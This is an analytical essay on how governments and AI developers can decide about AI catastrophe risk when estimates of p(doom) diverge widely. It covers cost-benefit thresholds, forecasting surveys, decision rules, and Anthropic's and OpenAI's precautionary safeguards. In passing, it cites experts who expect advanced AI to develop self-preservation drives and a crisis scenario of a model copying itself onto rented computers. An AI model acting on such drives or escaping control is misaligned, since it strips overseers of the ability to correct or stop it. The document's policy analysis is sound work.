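| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. That is still below the median estimates of 5% or 10% that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers. At those estimates the model supports very large spending, but it no longer supports large spending at a risk of 1%.

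Even at 1%, some spending may be worthwhile, because the first dollars could achieve more than the model assumes. In the model, spending 1% of one year's GDP removes only about 0.35% of the total risk. If a law requiring safety tests cost that much and removed a tenth of the risk, it would easily pay for itself. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may be right, but at low probabilities that depends on finding cheap measures that work.

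Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the very low probability of catastrophe estimated by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. But this is the most that complete safety would be worth, because they compare a risky AI with one that is certain to bring great wealth. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

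### Growth against extinction

Caution also has a downside if people give up the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how high a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for those benefits. In one version of his model, they must choose between using a powerful AI permanently and never using it. If they use it, there is some chance that everyone dies at once. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%.

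The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
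|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Each percentage is an action threshold, the risk above which people should refuse the AI. When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises the threshold by only about two points, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Halving the death rate raises the threshold to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. On these assumptions, medicine is a much better reason than wealth to take risks with AI.

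Small changes in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version, people choose how long to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. When γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never turn it on.

Jones says he doesn't mean these numbers to settle whether to shut AI down. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, but many people think extinction is worse. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

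### What a delay costs

Delaying AI only postpones its benefits. Suppose that AI would halve the world's death rate on arrival, as in the most optimistic column above. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lead to about 30 million additional deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 30 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

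Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support the delay if it would remove a twenty-fifth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.3% should oppose the delay even if it would remove all of the risk. If AI had only a one in ten chance of bringing such medicine, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay would be a tenth as large. It would also be smaller if researchers could keep using safer AI tools to develop drugs during the delay. Lost economic growth would raise it.

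Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to estimate the effect of a six-month pause. He assumed that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that the pause would cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He counted lost growth but no medical gains. In most cases the pause did more harm than good, with losses of around 0.4% of the value of the future. It helped only when extra wealth kept much of its value and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27%. Houlden also estimated the best length for a pause, but in 2025 he reported an error in that code and said the corrected code favoured a pause in some cases.

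Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones found that if AI halved the death rate and the planner hardly discounted future lives, she should accept a risk of extinction above 90%. Longer lives would mean a permanently larger population, and the extra lives would eventually outweigh almost any risk. But this result assumes that she must use the AI now or never. If she could use the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, she would lose only ten years of a very long future, so even a small cut in the risk would be worth more than the lost years.

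### Leaving out the far future

Longtermist arguments for preventing extinction count the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which makes L so large that almost any precaution passes the test. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, it would save eight lives on average, worth $80 million. If we also count future people, and 10¹⁶ of them might live, it would save 10 million lives on average, worth $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual output.

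In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) think that democratic governments can't use an argument that would require such large sacrifices from people now living. But they think governments should still spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies it. They would fund every measure that passes that test, plus any further measures citizens are willing to pay for to benefit future generations.

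The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees that concern for the future leads to such extreme demands. He also says that many moral views, including some based on what we owe to the past, treat the permanent end of humanity as especially bad and worth much extra effort to prevent. But a voter doesn't have to settle this to support a precaution that is justified even when counting only people alive today.

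### Is a 1% credence enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a modest probability of very high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory on which preventing extinction is worth 1 unit, and 1% confident in a theory on which it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,000 units, and nearly all of it comes from the theory she thinks is probably false. To dismiss the high stakes, she would have to show that this theory is extremely unlikely.

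Chappell was criticising another philosopher, David Thorstad, who had called the case for the "time of perils" hypothesis inconclusive. The hypothesis says that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives the next few centuries. This matters a great deal to longtermists. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last about another five centuries on average, so preventing extinction now would save only a modest future. If the risk fell to 0.002% a century, humanity would last about five million years on average.

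Thorstad calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit", because Chappell assigns a probability like 1% to a bold claim without giving new evidence for it. One could do the same for any claim about the future. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, although it would be terrible. The probabilities of incompatible predictions can't add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred of them can have a 1% chance each, and we can invent far more.

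The time of perils hypothesis also requires the risk to be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad adds that longtermists make the same move repeatedly. If an argument needs a 1% chance that the risk will fall, a 1% chance that the population will become enormous and a 1% chance that a disputed moral theory is true, and these are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in a million.

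Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for people who already found it reasonable. He also thinks the time of perils is much more credible than the time of carols. One reason to agree is that people want to survive and will try to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is trying to bring about a time of carols.

Chappell is right that an inconclusive case for high stakes is not a reason to ignore them, but Thorstad is also right that a credence of 1% needs support, since one in a billion is "not zero" either. The example that makes 1% look harmless works only because the rejected theory was worth a million times more.

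For AI, the dispute matters less if we count only people alive today, because then we don't need a view about the next million years. But we still have to multiply small probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if it arrived this decade, and a precaution would reduce that risk by a tenth. The table shows how much the precaution is worth to Americans at different credences that such AI will arrive.

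| Chance that superintelligence arrives | Chance that the precaution prevents extinction | Worth per person | Worth to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $17 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $340 million |
| one in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | $0.0001 | $34,000 |

At 1%, the precaution is worth about 0.1% of output a year for ten years. So a modest probability justifies a good deal of research and testing, but not a precaution that costs 1% of output a year. Justifying that cost would take evidence that superintelligence is much more likely, that it would be more dangerous, or that the precaution would work better.

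### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes compare spending on AI safety to giving in to a "Pascal's mugging". In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the expected gain worth more than what is in the wallet. Pascal hands it over because he believes in maximising expected value.

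One reply is that the mugger becomes less believable as he promises more. If he offers ten times as much and Pascal thinks him twenty times less likely to pay, the larger offer is worth half as much as the smaller one. The reply works if the mugger's credibility falls faster than his offer grows, but it is hard to show that this always happens.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a cut-off of about 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers about 5 in 10 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. A cut-off causes trouble when small risks add up. Cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death. Someone using Borel's cut-off could ignore the risk of a 30-mile ride, but if she rode that far every day for 40 years, her total risk would be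 more than 1%.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way out has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose you are certain to receive one extra year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a 99% chance of a vastly longer happy life, then to cut that chance by another 1% in exchange for a life vastly longer again, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking. But after about 3,500 swaps, your chance of getting anything has fallen to Monton's cut-off, so you will almost certainly get nothing in return for your extra year. To avoid this, you must either refuse a swap that lowers your chance only slightly, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

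The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a modest good for certain. He argues that people who reject it must accept something worse, such as letting their choices depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which they cannot change.

### The chance of making a difference

Saying that p(doom) is not small, as people often do, isn't enough to answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging. In an example from an online essay published in April 2026, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still refuse, because paying him would almost certainly not change the result.

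The relevant probability is the chance that the precaution prevents a disaster. If the precaution removes a share e of the risk, this chance is p × e, the same quantity as in the cost-loss rule.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. If that is right, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the spending would save lives at an average of $12,500 each. They point out that people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller probabilities. Their estimate is a judgment based on little evidence, so Thorstad's objection applies to it too.

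A single donor has a much smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe, about 1 in 100 billion for a $1,000 gift if each dollar does equal good. That is below Borel's cut-off but far above Monton's. One reason not to ignore such a small chance is that a million people giving $1,000 each would together have the full 1 in 100,000 chance. Similarly, one vote rarely decides an election, but people still have reason to care how millions of them vote.

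Donors should also subtract the chance that their money makes things worse. AI safety researchers disagree about which of their colleagues' projects increase the danger, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems. Suppose $1 billion has a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The net reduction in risk is 1 in 100,000, and a slightly more pessimistic estimate of the harm would make the spending a mistake, whatever p(doom) is.

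## What if nobody can give a defensible probability?

A threshold helps only someone who can say whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below it, and published estimates run from zero to nearly 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. LeCun's figure is uncertain, because Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post in which he put the chance below 1%. The difference matters because a chance of exactly zero would rule out every precaution, while a chance of 0.5% would not.

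### How far apart the estimates are

The most thorough attempt to narrow the gap was the 2022 tournament whose forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The table shows how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The figures come from AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should not use them.

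| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out.

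The gap was wider in a later study, for which the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Both groups were answering the same question, so the definition can't explain the difference between them.

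To look for an explanation, Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 replies fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The worried respondents knew more AI safety concepts. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

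Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worry also leads people to read about AI safety. Knowing about one central idea had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading a short article on the dangers barely changed anyone's mind.

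Field's survey also shows that some people judge the odds separately from the need for caution. About 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### When the question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND that language models drafted under human direction, still treats it as the most recent large survey of experts. AI Impacts asked different researchers different versions of the question about risk. Those who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median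 of 5%. Those who estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. When it asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then gave the same people some examples of low probabilities and asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates fell by a factor of about a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. A government that relied on the public's estimate would support very expensive precautions after the first survey and hardly any after the second.

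Neither format is obviously right. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, while giving examples of very rare events encourages very small answers. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. An employee of the institute guessed that experts would be less affected because most already had considered views, but a reader replied that even a much smaller effect could cut their estimates a thousandfold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

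### The case against using the numbers

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or appealing to personal judgment, and that none of these works for extinction by AI. They reposted the essay in October 2026, after warnings the previous month had made p(doom) famous.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers can use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory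 of technology and government with which to estimate the risk from AI.

That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found that the tournament's forecasters gave speculative reasons, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. In The Irish Times, Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates, saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

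A forecaster might still earn trust through her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores who is better.

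That number depends heavily on the set-up. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A forecasting institute could collect that many, but they would be about ordinary rare events, and someone who forecasts those well may still be wrong about superintelligent AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the danger. They favor policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. When they reposted the essay in AI as Normal Technology, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises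 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI.

### What refusing a number leaves open

A government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide what to do about it. Suppose a programme of safety tests is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.09%. A government that rejects the programme on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the chance were no higher than that, even if it has made no estimate.

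Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. He also thought that if governments choose policies that help when the risk is negligible, they should check that those policies also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do not avoid numbers entirely. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit for optimism near 0.015%.

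Their argument about legitimacy still stands despite these replies, because one can reasonably hold that people who want to restrict others must prove their case. The argument has less force against measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for research.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving numerical probabilities because people read words like "negligible" very differently, and because a probability can show how a crowd's view changes. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers printed confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

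One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that supports her case. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack that raises the risk to one in a thousand makes the overall chance of catastrophe at least one in 100,000. If this person had said only that the danger was "remote" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could have found the inconsistency.

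Hickman also proposes judging forecasters on short-term questions, but early results are discouraging. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The participants most and least worried about AI had agreed on most of the shorter-term questions, so the answers gave little basis for judging between them. Many questions concerned rare events or slow trends, and the typical participant did worse than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

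Questions about harm may be more revealing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent survey of its expert panel. The survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, as well as smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. People will learn the answers to some of these questions within years.

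### Deciding with a range

Someone who finds 10% and 0.01% equally credible has a credence of about 5% and can use the cost-loss rule as usual. People who can't say how credible each figure is can still act on the range, by taking a precaution if the whole range is above the precaution's threshold and rejecting it if the whole range is below.

Suppose US government advisers agree only that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is between 0.4% and 3%. Each precaution in the table would remove a tenth of the risk.

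| Cost each year | Action threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | 0.09% | take it |
| 1% of output | 0.9% | the range doesn't settle it |
| 10% of output | 9% | reject it |

If the whole range of probabilities lies above or below the threshold for acting, the advisers can reach a decision without agreeing on a number. The main objection is that the range doesn't settle the case where the threshold falls inside it, which is probably the one they are arguing about. A cautious government could act whenever the top of the range is above the threshold, and a government that puts the burden of proof on regulators could act only when the bottom is, but either choice is a judgment about whether acting needlessly is worse than failing to act. People can also dispute the limits of the range. If it has to include LeCun's 0% and Yampolskiy's near-certainty, it will contain any plausible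 threshold and never settle the decision.

### Belief and plausibility

In a 2026 brief, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed another way to express ignorance. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star on the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to a degree of 1/6, which CSET calls Belief. This is lower than the 1/3 you might estimate from the three sides you have seen. The unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures what you don't know, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

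Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a star comes up. If the chance of a star is 1/3, the ticket is worth 33 cents, so buying it makes sense. If you use Belief as the probability, the ticket is worth 17 cents, and if you use Plausibility, it is worth 67 cents. An adviser on AI might report a Belief in catastrophe of 2% and a Plausibility of 40%, because some evidence points towards catastrophe, much more points against it, and much is missing. CSET recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

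These questions would show whether an adviser who says "10%" has good evidence for that figure or almost none. But they often won't show what to do, since Belief and Plausibility give no answer for any ticket priced between 17 and 67 cents. Somebody also has to judge how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, and for AI that judgment is about as subjective as p(doom).

Combining several experts' judgments can also go badly wrong. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. The standard rule for merging such judgments discards everything on which the doctors contradict each other, so it assigns the tumour 100%.

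### Preparing for the worst

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. If a precaution causes a loss of 1 and is sure to prevent a disaster that would cause a loss of 100, the worst outcome is a loss of 1 with the precaution and 100 without it, so maximin favours the precaution.

The rule gives strange results when a precaution might fail. The table shows the losses in that case. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option in the same circumstances.

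| | No disaster | Disaster the precaution would stop | Disaster it would not stop | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Under maximin the government should now do nothing, because paying for a precaution and suffering the disaster anyway is slightly worse than suffering the disaster without having paid. The same reasoning would rule out wearing a seat belt. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret avoids this problem and favours the precaution. But a planner who follows this rule would take any precaution that costs less than half of the loss from the disaster, as if the chance of a preventable disaster were 50%.

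The main objection to both rules is that they ignore evidence about how likely the disaster is. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a bad job there and a good one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin he should take the bad job, however safe flying is.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only in unusual situations, where people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would risk an intolerable outcome by choosing anything else. Human extinction is clearly intolerable, but advanced AI might bring cures for common diseases, which sick people care about a great deal.

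### The precautionary principle

The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them. Some supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that if forecasters can't tell one tiny probability from another, society should be extremely averse to risk. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same ignorance in their essay but reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

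The precautionary principle has many versions. The weak one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Almost nobody disagrees with this, but it gives little guidance on which measures to take. A strong version would forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe.

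Cass Sunstein, the law professor who wrote about probability neglect, objects that the strong version forbids everything, including caution. Developing AI might kill everyone, and delaying it by a year might lead to about 30 million deaths by postponing medical advances. Nobody can rule out either harm, so the principle forbids both developing AI and delaying it. Sunstein supports a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

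The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A usable version has to state how bad a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, before precautions are due. It must also be consistent, meaning that it can't rule out the precaution it recommends. If the rule covers any credible threat to at least a billion lives, it applies to extinction but not to the year's delay, so it can support the delay. If it covers threats to 10 million lives, it applies to both and recommends nothing. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the less costly, so he would prefer safety tests to a pause if they met the same goal at lower cost.

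Steel's rule applies to "credible" threats, and deciding which threats are credible takes at least a rough judgment of likelihood. If any imaginable threat counted, the rule would require protection against absurd ones. If a threat counts only when it is likely enough, people who disagree about p(doom) will disagree about whether the rule applies.

### Plans that work in many futures

Governments prepare for wars and terrorist attacks without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way, as a source of scenarios to prepare for.

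Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, and emerging risks more than two years away. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above that limit. But their estimate for the whole period to 2030 was only one in a million, which is below the limit, so the assessment could omit the danger until it was close.

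Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios of AI crises, such as a model copying itself onto rented computers, and rated what a government would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking the risks. They tried several decision rules, including one that favours abilities useful in most futures and one that considers only the worst cases. The abilities to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, so a government could begin with those before deciding how cautious to be. But when the researchers counted only abilities that would stop a crisis outright, limiting the use of a dangerous model came first. These results are tentative because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each.

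The main objection is that choosing a list of scenarios implicitly assigns them probabilities. Suppose measure A helps in 6 of 8 scenarios and measure B in the other 2, so A looks better. If planners add eight more variations on the scenarios in which B helps, B helps in 10 of 16 and A in only 6, so B looks better even though nobody has learned anything about the world. This bias can arise in practice, since 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA once used for national planning involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit it by choosing in advance the ways in which scenarios should differ, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose, and covering every combination. That makes the choices visible, but a far-fetched combination still counts as much as a likely one.

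### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its dangers comes slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

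How long a government should wait before acting depends on what it would learn and what it would lose by waiting. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 100 if taken now. In a year the government will know whether the danger is real, but the precaution will then prevent only half of the loss. If the government waits, it loses nothing if there is no danger and 53 if there is (3 for the precaution and 50 in damage). It should therefore act now if it thinks the chance of danger is above 3/53, or about 6%. If the only evidence would be the disaster itself, the government would lose the full 100 by waiting when the danger is real, so it should act now at any chance above 3%.

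A government can decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI systems completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. People then don't have to agree on p(doom) today, but whoever picks the trigger has to judge how much time would remain after it.

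## How do AI developers and other institutions act on a danger they cannot confirm?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that lists, in advance, dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the extra safeguards that a model with those abilities must have. But tests often fail to show whether a model has one of these abilities. Since May 2025 both companies have repeatedly imposed stricter safeguards while saying they did not know whether the model needed them. Under the cost-loss rule, this makes sense when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

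### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below that threshold, so the company could have to apply the protections without confirming that a model had this capability.

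In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, though it did not claim that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. The company said that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and might return to the older protections if those proved sufficient. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

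Anthropic had decided to act early partly so that the protections would be working before a model definitely needed them, and partly to start improving them through use. Both reasons would hold even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless. Since some of the spending paid for practice that was useful either way, a lower probability of danger is enough to justify the rest.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. They required extra computing power, which Anthropic described as moderate, and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

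Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He said only that the model was close enough for the company to lean towards caution.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The company treated the model as "High" in biology, a level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

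The evidence was mixed. The model beat OpenAI's earlier models on one set of problems about laboratory procedures but scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On another set, about viruses, it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the human average. Seven invited experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found that it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

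OpenAI argued that each recent improvement looked minor but that several together could push a model over the threshold. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, no comparison between one model and the next would look alarming, yet the total increase would be ten points. A company that waited for one decisive jump might never act. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better tools might reveal abilities that the testers missed.

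Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was less careful. Its headline left out the doubt, and its first sentence restored some of it with "might". The article then said that OpenAI had classed the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had used those words in a sentence saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

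OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5 the following month. In February 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology, so a precaution against an unconfirmed danger had become routine.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes and runs computer code. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), serious past attacks all required finding usable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The company tests for each of these skills, but considers passing all three tests necessary and not sufficient for High capability, partly because its simulated network lacks the defences of a real target.

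The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on the consistency test with a score of 87%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and passed every test. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. A company that uses a cut-off will sometimes treat two nearly identical models differently.

If every dangerous model passes the tests, a model that fails one is not dangerous. How strongly a pass suggests danger depends on how many less capable models would also pass. Someone who starts with a 20% credence that the model has High capability should move to about 33% if half of the less capable models would pass, and to about 71% if only a tenth would. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" High capability is consistent with both figures.

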